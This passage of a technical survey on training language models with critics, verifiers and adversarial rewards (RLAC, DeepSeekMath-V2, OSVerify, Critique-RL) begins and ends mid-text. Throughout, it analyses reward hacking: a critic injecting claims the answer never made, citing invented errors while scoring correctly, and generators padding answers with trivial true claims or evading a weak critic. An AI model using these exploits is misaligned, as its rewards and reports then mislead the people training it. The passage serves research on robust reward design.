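$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)}$$

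If a verifier is right 90% of the time and checks 100 accusations, 40 of them against false claims, it correctly confirms 36 of those 40 and wrongly confirms 6 of the 60 against true claims. So 36 of its 42 confirmations, or 86%, are correct. If only 19 of the accused claims are false, it correctly confirms about 17 accusations and wrongly confirms about 8, so 68% of its confirmations are correct. The share falls because more of the accused claims are true, even though the verifier is as accurate as before.

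In RLAC's experiments, late in training, the verifier confirmed about 40% of the accusations made by a critic that trained alongside the generator and about 19% of those made by a frozen critic. These figures include the verifier's mistakes, so the true shares could be lower. If a verifier with 90% accuracy confirms 40% of accusations, about 37.5% of the accused claims are false and 84% of the confirmations are correct. If it confirms 19%, about 11% of the accused claims are false and 53% of the confirmations are correct.

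In an older study, *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) directly checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of scientific papers. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. The other figures below are calculated from published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Verifier | Claims checked | Share of "error" verdicts that were right |
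|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Summaries of papers, against their abstracts | 66% |
| SAFE with GPT-4.1 | Research reports | about 46% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | Research reports | about 80% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | Research reports | about 86% |
| NewsBench verifier | Answers about news and politics | about 50% |

As the generator improves, fewer of its claims are false, so an unchanged verifier gives a less trustworthy reward. In Min and colleagues' tests of three systems, factual precision rose from 42.5% for InstructGPT to 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, while the F1 of their ChatGPT-based verifier on unsupported claims fell from 87.5 to 80.2 and then 65.8. Much of the drop occurred because unsupported claims became rarer, which would also have lowered the F1 of a verifier that called every claim unsupported. PerplexityAI also copied text from search results,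 which may have made its claims harder to judge.

Verifier mistakes matter more with current models because few of their claims are false. Wilde and colleagues' verifier marked between 0.85% and 4.3% of claims as false in answers from four models released by May 2026, all with web search available. If 4.3% of claims are false and a verifier with 90% accuracy checks them all, only about 29% of the errors it reports are real. A critic helps by choosing claims that are more likely to be false, so a larger share of the errors the verifier reports are real.

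The claims a critic chooses may be harder to verify than ordinary claims. The NewsBench verifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true claims in its test set. It can't have been wrong that often on the full benchmark, where it called fewer than 5% of all claims false, so the test set probably contained a much larger share of borderline claims. A critic looking for errors will also tend to pick borderline claims, so a verifier's accuracy on ordinary claims may overstate how well it works in training.

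To keep the reward equally trustworthy as the share of false claims falls from 40% to 19% in the earlier example, the verifier's accuracy would have to rise from 90% to about 96%. That would keep 86% of its confirmations correct. Reducing false alarms matters most. If the verifier still catches 90% of false claims, it can wrongly judge only about 3.5% of true claims to be false, compared with 10% before.

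A verifier's mistakes, like a critic's, do less harm when they are random than when they are systematic. Suppose each training pair contains one answer whose accused claim passed verification and one whose accused claim failed, and 19% of accused claims are false. If the verifier is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are random, both claims are true in about 31% of pairs. Those pairs add noise, but fewer than 1% of all pairs favour a false claim over a true one. If the verifier instead always rejects true facts that Wikipedia omits, the generator learns to leave those facts out.

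## How a critique is checked before it counts

Looking up a claim settles whether it is true, but a critique can be wrong in other ways. It may attribute to the answer a claim that isn't there, give a bad reason for doubting the claim, or treat a trivial mistake as serious. Developers can therefore check whether the criticized statement is in the answer, whether it is false, whether the error is serious, and whether acting on the critique improves the answer. Which of these they check depends mostly on the task and the evidence they have.

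### Is the accused statement in the answer?

The check in *RLAC* uses only two of a critique's three parts, the sentence number and the short false claim. An entailment test first determines whether anyone who accepts the numbered sentence must also accept the claim. For example, a sentence stating that Einstein was born in New York City and later moved to Europe entails the claim that he was born in New York City. Only claims that pass this test go on to the Wikipedia check.

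The test is necessary because the Wikipedia check uses only the critic's claim, not the biography. Suppose a biography correctly says Einstein was born in Ulm, but the critic claims that sentence 2 says he was born in New York City. Wikipedia contradicts a New York birth, so a lookup alone would confirm the "error". The critic would earn 1, and the generator would earn 0 for a correct biography. Wu and colleagues call this exploit information injection. It would be the easiest way for the critic to earn reward, since making up a falsehood about Einstein takes much less knowledge than finding a real mistake in a text about him. If the critic learned to do it every time, every biography would fail, and DPO would have no passing answers to pair with the failing ones.

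The entailment test has to tolerate rewording because the critic shortens and rephrases the sentence it criticizes, so it may miss small distortions. If a biography mentioned "academic positions at several institutions" and the critic changed this to "professorships at several institutions", a lenient test might accept the stronger claim. Wikipedia might then contradict something the generator never wrote. The prompt limits the claim to eight words to keep it narrow, but the program doesn't seem to enforce this, since the trained critic's claim about Amina Wadud's Friday prayer is fifteen words long.

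Neither step checks the critic's reason. A critic that disputes the New York birthplace by wrongly claiming that Einstein was born in Munich would still earn its reward. This doesn't directly harm the generator's reward, which should be 0 whenever the disputed claim is false, but the check doesn't train the critic to explain errors correctly.

In the programming experiments, the critique is a test input. Before comparing outputs, the checking program also discards any test that fails to run on the reference solution or gives no well-defined output there. In one example, a function was supposed to enlarge a drawing canvas by adding blank pixels around the existing picture, but the generated code erased the picture. Before training, the critic proposed an empty canvas, where the bug makes no difference. After training, it proposed enlarging a filled two-by-two canvas to three by three, which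 exposes the bug. A test input can't misquote the code, because it makes no claim about what the code contains.

The training depends on the verdicts. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random labels, the generator's FActScore on biographies fell slightly, from 0.619 before training to 0.607 after.

### Is the named error real?

An encyclopedia can't show whether one step of a new mathematical proof follows from the last, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to check another's critiques. Their work deals with proofs rather than factual claims, and their checker is a trained model rather than an outside source. But it is the most detailed published account of how a critic can exploit a reward that doesn't depend on the reasons it gives.

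They call the model that reads proofs a verifier, but in the terms used here it is a critic. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The critic reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any errors it finds, and gives a score *s′*. If the experts' score is *s*, its first reward was

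$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns 0.5.

This reward depends on the score but not on the errors listed in the analysis. Given a flawed proof, the critic could correctly score it 0, cite errors that don't exist, and still earn the full reward. Its analysis would then be little help in revising the proof, and its score might be correct only by chance.

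Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification. Mathematicians rated a set of the critic's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether the errors existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings. Its rating then became a third factor in the critic's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

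Here $R_{\text{score}}$ is the term $1 - |s' - s|$ from the first reward. Because the factors multiply, a correct score now receives no reward if its analysis is rated 0, and half the reward if its analysis is rated 0.5. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also produced these ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the critic learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly. Meta-verification improved the critic's reasons, but the critic's accuracy in telling good proofs from bad ones did not change.

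Models often reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reasons. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 888 proofs that experts had already analysed. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. The average gap across all the models was 12.3 percentage points.

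Kong and colleagues also trained two versions of a critic, rewarding one for its verdicts alone and the other for its reasons as well. The version rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other. Its balanced F1, which combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, was 69.0, compared with 66.4. Checking the reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, unlike in DeepSeek's experiment, although the test set had only 94 proofs.

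Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier compares each critique with an expert's written analysis of the same proof, so it works only on proofs that an expert has already analysed. Its ratings agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier works on any proof, but it has no expert analysis to compare the critique with and may make the same mistakes as the critic.

### Rewarding a generator for admitting its errors

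Shao and colleagues also used these checks to train the generator, which writes a proof *Y* followed by its own analysis *Z* and a score *s′*. The critic scores the proof, and the same model, now acting as meta-verifier, rates the generator's analysis. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

where $R_Y = s$ is now the critic's score for the proof. The following table gives the reward for answers in the correct format.

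| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declares the proof correct | 0 |
| 0 | Scores it 0 and diagnoses the flaw accurately | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | Declares the proof correct | 0.38 to 0.50, depending on the rating of its analysis |
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 and diagnoses the faults accurately | 0.62 |
| 1 | Scores it 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | Recognises it as correct, with an accurate analysis | 1 |

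A generator that can't solve a problem therefore gets a higher reward for identifying where its proof fails than for claiming success. It can't increase its reward by deliberately writing bad proofs and reporting their errors, because even a correct proof that it wrongly rejects earns more than three times as much as a bad proof whose errors it reports accurately. *RLAC* has no equivalent reward for admitting errors. A biography with a false birthplace earns 0 even if the generator marks the birthplace as uncertain, unless the critic or the entailment test takes the hedge into account.

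These incentives depend on how accurate the critic's scores are. If the critic passes a flawed proof, the generator can earn the full reward by declaring the proof correct, and an honest warning would reduce its reward by up to 0.24.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the critic needs new training examples that contain them. Shao and colleagues at first had experts label these proofs, then automated the work in four steps:

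1. The critic writes *n* independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the model writes *m* assessments of whether the error is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports an error that survives, the label is 1. In all other cases, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

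As a hypothetical example, suppose the critic writes 16 analyses, *k* is 2, and each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the real flaw in a bad proof. If the analyses are independent and every real finding is confirmed, about 86% of bad proofs get the right label, 11% are set aside and 3% pass as correct. Suppose also that each analysis of a sound proof has a 1% chance of containing an invented error that survives the vote. About 85% of sound proofs then get the right label, 14% are set aside and 1% are marked as flawed. If *k* were 1, about 15% of sound proofs would be marked as flawed, which is why one confirmed error isn't enough to mark a proof as flawed.

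In practice, the analyses all come from one model, so they miss the same kinds of flaw. If a proof's only flaw is of a kind the critic never detects, the proof gets the label 1, and the next version of the critic learns from that label to accept the flaw.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure. Expert marking of the finished model's competition proofs offers some support. The proofs for problems the model fully solved passed all 64 of its own checks, and it usually identified the real faults in its work on the problems it didn't solve.

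### Is the error serious?

A real error can still be too small to justify rejecting an answer. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as substantive errors. *RLAC* also ignores severity, penalizing the generator as much for calling a church hall a mosque as for inventing a birthplace.

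Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) explicitly check for severity in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Their system, OSVerify, screens AI-written mathematical solutions so that experts spend less time reading bad ones. One component reports errors and another decides whether each report is correct, much as in a verifier-gated reward, although OSVerify doesn't train a generator.

A component called the proposer looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half, and usually splits each half once more. With two rounds of splitting, it examines up to seven overlapping pieces, always with the full solution available for context. A validator then takes each possible error separately and classifies it 16 times as not real, minor or substantial. The share of "substantial" verdicts becomes that error's score. The solution's score is the highest among its possible errors, and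 OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

Nie and colleagues chose this design because they expected a named error to be easier to judge than a whole solution. They tested this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 when judging solutions and 0.90 when judging accusations. The comparison is loose because the cases differ, but it supports the idea of making a reward depend on specific accusations.

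Nie and colleagues then measured how many flawed solutions the system could reject while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The comparison method, voting, asked the same model for 16 verdicts on each whole solution. All the figures below are for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model they chose so that it could not reliably solve the problems.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
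|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (recent competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, the number of flawed solutions left for an expert to read fell by 46%, or by 57% with the trained validator. Training helped most when the validator was not allowed to reject any valid solutions. Under that condition, the untrained validator rejected none of the flawed Putnam solutions, while the trained one rejected 85.8%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues set each threshold using valid solutions from the test set itself. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the validator might reject more valid solutions than intended.

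The training labels came partly from reference answers. Every accusation against a valid solution counted as a negative example. For invalid solutions, an untrained validator with access to the reference answer judged each accusation five times. Accusations that received at least three "substantial" verdicts became positive examples, and Nie and colleagues discarded the rest because they couldn't be sure of them.

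Taking the highest score makes it more likely that a sound solution is rejected, because each additional accusation gives the validator another chance to make a mistake. If the validator wrongly confirms 2% of false accusations, and its mistakes are independent, a sound solution that receives ten false accusations has about an 18% chance of rejection. The validator therefore has to be more accurate when the proposer searches more thoroughly.

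With frontier models in both roles, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues reviewed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after the mistakes were corrected. A reward of 0 for any confirmed error would have given these papers the same score as worthless ones.

### Does acting on the critique improve the answer?

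If the generator will revise its answer, developers can also judge a critique by how it changes the answer. Untrained critics often lead the generator to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *CRITIC-R1*, using a generator that searches Wikipedia and answers from five retrieved passages. The generator answered 48.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly without a critic, and 46.8% after revisions suggested by an untrained critic.

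Their critic, a model with 3 billion parameters, gives a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure), the location of the error, a reason and a suggested fix. For training, a stronger model saw the reference answer and wrote several critiques of each attempt. The majority verdict became the reference verdict *v\**, and the best critique that agreed with it became the model to imitate. The reward for a verdict depends on whether the answer was right:

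| | Critic: correct | Critic: incorrect | Critic: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Answer wrong | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The reward penalizes a false alarm much more than a missed error. If the critic thinks an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, calling it wrong has an expected reward of 1.5*p* − 1, and approving it has an expected reward of 0.7 − *p*. Calling it wrong is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above 0.68. For an answer that is either right or wrong, "unsure" is never the best choice, because one of the other verdicts always has a higher expected reward. This may help explain why the trained critic used "unsure" less often.

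The second stage of training adds rewards for the rest of the critique, but only if the verdict $\hat{v}$ is right:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{verdict}} + \mathbb{1}[\hat{v} = v^*]\,\big(r_{\text{location}} + r_{\text{reason}} + r_{\text{fix}} + r_{\text{aux}}\big)$$

where $r_{\text{aux}}$ penalises empty or generic advice such as "search again". The gate prevents the critic from earning reward for a plausible explanation of an error that doesn't exist. Once the gate is open, however, the check is weak. The reason earns reward for sharing words with the reference critique, and the fix for sharing words and keywords, so a critique with the right vocabulary and the wrong logic can still score well.

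After training, the generator's accuracy with the critic was 50.6% on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, which the critic hadn't trained on, it was 57.5%, compared with 51.6% without a critic. The average gain over five datasets was 3.0 points. The share of right answers the critic wrongly flagged fell from 12.9% to 4.6%, but the share of wrong answers it caught also fell, from 33.1% to 17.7%.

That tradeoff may suit revision, where needless changes do harm, but it makes for a poor reward. If the generator received a reward of 1 whenever the critic raised no objection, the reward gap between right and wrong answers would be 0.20 with the untrained critic but only 0.13 with the trained one. If the generator is to be rewarded when a cautious critic raises no objection, the critic needs another incentive to find errors.

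Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, show what happens when the result of the revision is the critic's only reward. Their generator solves a mathematical problem, the critic comments, and the generator tries again. Only the critic trains, and an answer key determines whether each attempt is right. They tried three rewards based on these attempts, all of which failed in one of two ways:

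- Rewarding a correct second attempt, or an improvement over the first, made the critic too conservative. It protected right answers by encouraging the generator to leave its work alone, and wrong answers mostly stayed wrong.
- Paying 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, made the critic too aggressive. It corrected more errors but didn't learn to leave right answers alone.

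In each case, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues therefore separated judging from helping. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the key and 0 if not, whatever the generator does next. In the second stage, it earns

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the second attempt is right and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is the first-stage reward for a correct verdict. A KL penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version so that it doesn't forget how to judge.

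On MATH, a set of competition problems, a generator with 3 billion parameters answered 36.9% correctly by itself. The other results show that both stages contributed.

| Critic (3B model, MATH) | Right after revision | Critic's verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, with no reward for judging in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
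| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Most of the improvement over the generator alone appears even with the weakest critic. Some of that improvement probably comes from having a second attempt, as in the puzzle experiments of Stechly and colleagues. The difference between critics is better evidence of what the reward design adds, about four points over supervised training.

A successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was true. A critic might wrongly object to one step and prompt the generator to recheck its work and fix a different one. Similarly, if a biography says Einstein was born in New York and the critic says it was Munich, the generator might search, find Ulm, and improve the biography because of a false correction. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o review 600 critiques that had led to a successful correction, and it rated 93.3% of them as high quality. Helpful but poor critiques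 therefore seem to be uncommon in mathematics, at least by GPT-4o's standards.

Xi and colleagues also tried the method on news summaries, which have no answer key. In place of a key, they used a reward model trained to predict which texts people prefer. Its average score for the summaries rose from 19.69 without a critic to 20.81 with the trained critic. The score measures predicted preference, so the increase doesn't show that the revised summaries contained fewer unsupported statements.

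### What gets past each check

All of these checks filter out false accusations, but none can recover an error that the critic never named. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify rejected about 85% of flawed solutions even with an untrained validator. Training the validator didn't raise that rate, because the proposer hadn't named a substantial error in the remaining solutions. Splitting solutions into smaller pieces helped up to a point, and most of the benefit came in the first two rounds.

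The biography of Amina Wadud, for example, calls her a professor at the University of Durham, although she taught for many years at Virginia Commonwealth University. The critic did not name this error before or after training, so the claim went unchecked both times.

| Check | Outside evidence | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment test, then Wikipedia lookup | Wikipedia, for every accusation | Claims the answer doesn't make, and claims Wikipedia supports | Trivial errors, wrong reasons, and accusations against true claims that Wikipedia omits |
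| Meta-verification of proof critiques | Expert ratings, during training | Invented errors that accompany a correct score | Invented errors that the meta-verifier also believes |
| Sorting errors by severity | Reference answers, to train the validator | Invented and minor errors | Accusations the validator misjudges, with more chances for a mistake as accusations multiply |
| Diagnostic reward gated on the verdict | Reference answers, during training | Explanations that accompany a wrong verdict | Faulty explanations that resemble the reference critique |
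| Reward for a successful revision | An answer key, during training | Critiques that leave or make the answer wrong | False critiques that happen to prompt a good revision |

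## How a checked critique becomes a reward for both models

Each checked critique yields one bit of information, which is whether the verifier confirmed the error. *RLAC* uses these bits to train a generator and a critic with opposed rewards. Wu and colleagues argue that this game between the two models has the same solution as the goal of making every claim in an answer true. Their argument requires a critic that never misses an error, which no real critic achieves.

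### From a list of claims to a game

Let *x* be a prompt, *y* an answer and *C(y)* the set of claims in the answer. For each claim *c*, the verifier returns *R(x, y, c)*, which is 1 if the claim passes and 0 if it fails. The generator $\pi_g$ should then maximise

$$\max_{\pi_g} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_g(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ \prod_{c \in C(y)} R(x,y,c) \Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over prompts and then over the generator's answers. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so the average is the chance that an answer contains no error. Wu and colleagues attach the set of checks to the prompt rather than the answer. That suits code, where the same tests apply to any program, but the claims in a biography depend on what the generator wrote.

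This goal doesn't require the answer to contain any claims. An answer with none scores 1, because a product with no factors equals 1. In the biography experiments, the prompt prevents this by asking for exactly four or eight sentences.

Computing the product directly would mean checking every claim. But since each factor is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest factor:

$$\prod_{c \in C(y)} R(x,y,c) \;=\; \min_{c \in C(y)} R(x,y,c)$$

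If four claims score 1, 1, 0 and 1, both sides are 0. The right-hand side is easier to work with because one failing claim is enough to make it 0. But someone still has to find that claim, and for code the search never ends because there is no limit to the inputs a program might receive.

The last step gives the search to a critic. The critic $\pi_c(c \mid x, y)$ reads the prompt and the answer and assigns a probability to each claim it might dispute. Training pushes the critic to make *R* as low as possible and the generator to make it as high as possible:

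$$\max_{\pi_g} \min_{\pi_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_g(\cdot \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_c(\cdot \mid x,y)} \big[ R(x,y,c) \big]$$

The average of *R* over the critic's choices can't be lower than the minimum. It equals the minimum only if the critic always disputes a false claim when the answer contains one. With such a critic, the game and the original goal have the same solution.

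### What happens when the critic misses errors

Wu and colleagues cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) for this equivalence. In that work, an attacker makes small changes to a picture to cause an image classifier to misclassify it, and training adjusts the classifier to withstand the worst change the attacker can find. If the classifier's loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can fool it. That guarantee depends on finding the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues tested their search by restarting it 100,000 times on each of several images. The restarts ended at very similar losses, which suggests that the search was close to the worst case, although it could have missed isolated exceptions.

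Wu and colleagues report no similar test of their critic. They measure how often its claims of error are confirmed, but not how often it misses an error when an answer contains one.

The effect of those misses is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wholly correct, and *h* the chance that the critic disputes a false claim when there is one. If the verifier makes no mistakes, a correct answer always earns 1 and a flawed answer earns 1 whenever the critic misses. The generator's average reward is therefore

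$$q + (1-q)(1-h) \;=\; 1 - h(1-q) \;\ge\; q$$

The average reward is thus an upper bound on the share of answers that are wholly correct, and it can be far above the true share. An average reward of 0.6 could mean that 60% of answers are flawless and the critic finds an error in each of the others, or that no answer is flawless and the critic finds an error 40% of the time. In *RLAC*, about 60% of the trained critic's accusations failed late in training, but the finished models' eight-sentence test biographies still averaged three to five false claims, depending on the model's size. Unless a few biographies contained most of the errors, far fewer than 60% were flawless.

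A rising reward is just as ambiguous, because the generator can increase it by making fewer errors or by making errors that the critic overlooks. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to a particular adversary as the gap between its true risk and the risk measured using that adversary. They found large gaps in published defences for image classifiers, including one whose accuracy was 75% under the attacks originally used to evaluate it but 0% under a stronger attack.

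The bound also depends on the verifier. If the verifier rejects true claims, some correct answers earn 0, and the average reward can fall below *q*.

A critic can also be too weak to support any training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-parameter example in which the search for the worst input stops at a flat point. The resulting update is zero, so training stops even though a damaging input exists. Similarly, if the critic in RLAC disputed only true claims, every answer would pass, leaving no rejected answers for DPO.

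### Why an imperfect critic can help early on

If the critic chose claims at random, an answer's chance of passing one check would be the share of its claims that are true, so its average reward would equal its factual precision. A perfect critic would give the all-or-nothing reward in the original goal. A real critic falls between the two, and the better it gets at finding errors, the less partial credit the generator receives.

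The partial credit is useful early in training. Before training, Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies averaged about 12 false claims out of 34, so very few can have been flawless. A perfect critic would have failed nearly all of them, leaving almost no passing answers to learn from. Chen and colleagues decided against combining DPO with their own all-or-nothing reward because of a similar problem, in which all the answers to many prompts got the same score. RLAC can use DPO from such a poor start only because its critic lets some flawed answers through. The critic therefore has to improve along with the generator, because a critic lenient enough to be useful at first would be too lenient later.

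### One round of training

A round of RLAC has six steps:

1. The generator writes *K* answers to each prompt.
2. The critic reads each answer and names suspected errors.
3. The verifier checks that each named claim is in the answer and then whether it is true.
4. Answers that pass become preferred examples and answers with a confirmed error become rejected ones. DPO updates the generator on pairs of answers to the same prompt.
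5. For each answer, the critic's confirmed critiques become preferred examples and its failed ones become rejected examples. DPO updates the critic on these pairs.
6. The program moves the reference models forward and starts the next round with new answers.

A critique can fail in step 5 because the claim it criticizes is true or because the answer doesn't contain that claim, and both failures count the same in the critic's training. The published algorithm marks the critic's update as optional, and without it the critic stays static.

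When the reference models move, DPO's pull towards the reference limits how far a model moves in one round, but not how far it drifts from the original model over the whole run. The training therefore relies more on the verifier to keep it on course.

The algorithm and the experiments differ in one respect. The pseudocode draws one critique per answer for the generator's update and a separate set of *N* critiques for the critic's. In the biography experiments, the critic proposes four critiques per answer, and an appendix describes the preferred answer as one that passes all of them. The generator's reward is then

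$$r(x,y) = \prod_{j=1}^{N} R(x,y,c_j)$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the claims the critic disputed. The reported costs fit this description. With 120 training prompts, ten answers per prompt and four critiques per answer, a round requires 4,800 checks. Sixteen rounds would require 76,800, exactly the total for the largest biography run, and the totals for the other biography runs are also multiples of 4,800. The same four checks therefore seem to serve both models.

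Suppose three of ten biographies of one person pass all four checks. Pairing those three with the seven that fail yields up to 21 pairs for the generator. If the verifier confirms one of the four critiques of a biography and rejects the other three, that biography yields up to three pairs for the critic. A biography whose critiques all succeed or all fail yields no pairs for the critic.

### How many answers and critiques to sample

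A larger *K* makes it more likely that a prompt has both a passing and a failing answer, which DPO needs. A larger *N* helps the critic find more kinds of error, but it takes more compute and leaves fewer answers that pass every check. Wu and colleagues used *K* = 10 for biographies and *K* = 8 for code, following the methods they compared against. They used *N* = 4 for biographies because there were few prompts and many kinds of possible error. *N* = 2 was enough for code, with about 2,000 problems and tests that give a definite result.

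The best value of *N* depends on how often accusations succeed, which changes during training. The table gives the share of prompts that would have at least one passing and one failing answer, assuming ten answers per prompt and independent checks.

| Critiques per answer (*N*) | Checks per prompt | Usable prompts if 50% of accusations succeed | Usable prompts if 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | over 99% | 65% |
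| 2 | 20 | 94% | 88% |
| 4 | 40 | 48% | 99% |
| 8 | 80 | 4% | over 99% |

When half the accusations succeed, four critiques per answer waste about half the prompts, because every answer to those prompts fails. About a third are wasted with one critique per answer when only a tenth of accusations succeed, because every answer passes. Starting with one or two critiques and adding more as the generator improves might therefore use the verifier more efficiently than a fixed *N*. The share of usable prompts is probably lower than these figures imply, because the checks aren't independent. All ten biographies of an obscure person may fail, while all ten of a famous person pass.

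### Why the critic has to aim

Four random checks are nearly enough to find errors reliably in an average biography from the untrained Qwen3-8B. If they were fully reliable, there would be no need to train a critic.

| Biography | One random check finds an error | Four random checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: 12 false claims of 34 | 35% | 84% |
| After RLAC: 3 false claims of 27 | 11% | 39% |

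Random checking gets much worse as errors become rarer. It would take 12 random checks, almost half the number needed to check every claim, to have an 84% chance of finding at least one of the three remaining errors. A critic that picks out the claims most likely to be wrong avoids most of those checks, and the saving grows as the generator improves.

The trained critic picks out false claims better than chance. Its accusations succeeded about 40% of the time late in training, roughly two to four times the rate expected from random accusations, since only 11% to 18% of the claims in the finished models' eight-sentence test biographies were false. The comparison is approximate because the success rate comes from training and the shares of false claims come from test biographies. The frozen critic's success rate of about 19% was close to the share of false claims (about 18%) in biographies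 by a generator trained against a frozen critic, so by then it may have done no better than chance.

The generator becomes less accurate while the critic is still learning this skill. In the first rounds with Qwen3-8B, factual precision fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.641. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the untrained critic, which often disputed minor details or true statements. Precision then rose as the critic improved. One remedy would be to train the critic on the original model's answers for a few rounds before updating the generator.

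### Why a failed accusation counts in the generator's favour

RLAC gives the generator the full reward when the critic's accusation fails, even though the rest of the answer hasn't been checked. If the critic misquoted the answer, the verifier may not have checked any of the answer's claims.

Answers that survive the critique are rewarded without proof that they are correct, mainly because the alternatives are worse. Withholding the reward until someone had shown the answer to be correct would mean checking every claim, which is the work the critic is there to avoid. Ignoring the surviving answers would leave only failures, and DPO can't train on those alone. DPO only needs the preferred answer to be better than the rejected one more often than not, and an answer that survived a search for errors is usually better than one with a confirmed error. Chen and colleagues give answers a similar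 benefit of the doubt.

Most passing answers may still contain errors. Suppose 1% of answers are flawless, as in the early tests of MiMo-7B's biographies, and each of four independent critiques has a 40% chance of finding an error in a flawed answer. A flawed answer then passes all four 13% of the time. Because flawed answers are so common, only about 7% of the passing answers are flawless. The other 93% also enter training as preferred examples, and DPO can reinforce their undetected errors because it treats each text as a whole.

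Some pairs also have the worse answer marked as better. For example, one biography might have three false claims out of 27 and another might have six. If each receives one random check and only one biography passes, there is about a 30% chance that it is the worse one. With four random checks each, the chance is still about 25%. These mistakes are tolerable if they are scattered, since the better answer still wins most of the time. A falsehood that the critic never disputes does more harm, as it does in self-critique.

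### All-or-nothing or graded rewards

A graded reward, such as factual precision, uses more information. It distinguishes a biography with one error from a biography with ten, whereas an all-or-nothing reward gives both 0. However, the generator can raise a graded reward without correcting anything. A biography with three false claims out of 27 has a precision of 89%, and adding nine true but trivial claims raises it to 92%.

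Models trained on such rewards seem to exploit this. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, a method whose reward depends on the numbers of supported and total claims, with a small extra term for relevance. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler claims, so FactGRPO's reward can't be the only cause.

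Chen and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore, a graded score based on the share of supported claims. Models trained on VeriScore added irrelevant facts or retreated to general statements that were trivially true. The researchers then tried three variations to find out which part of their own design mattered:

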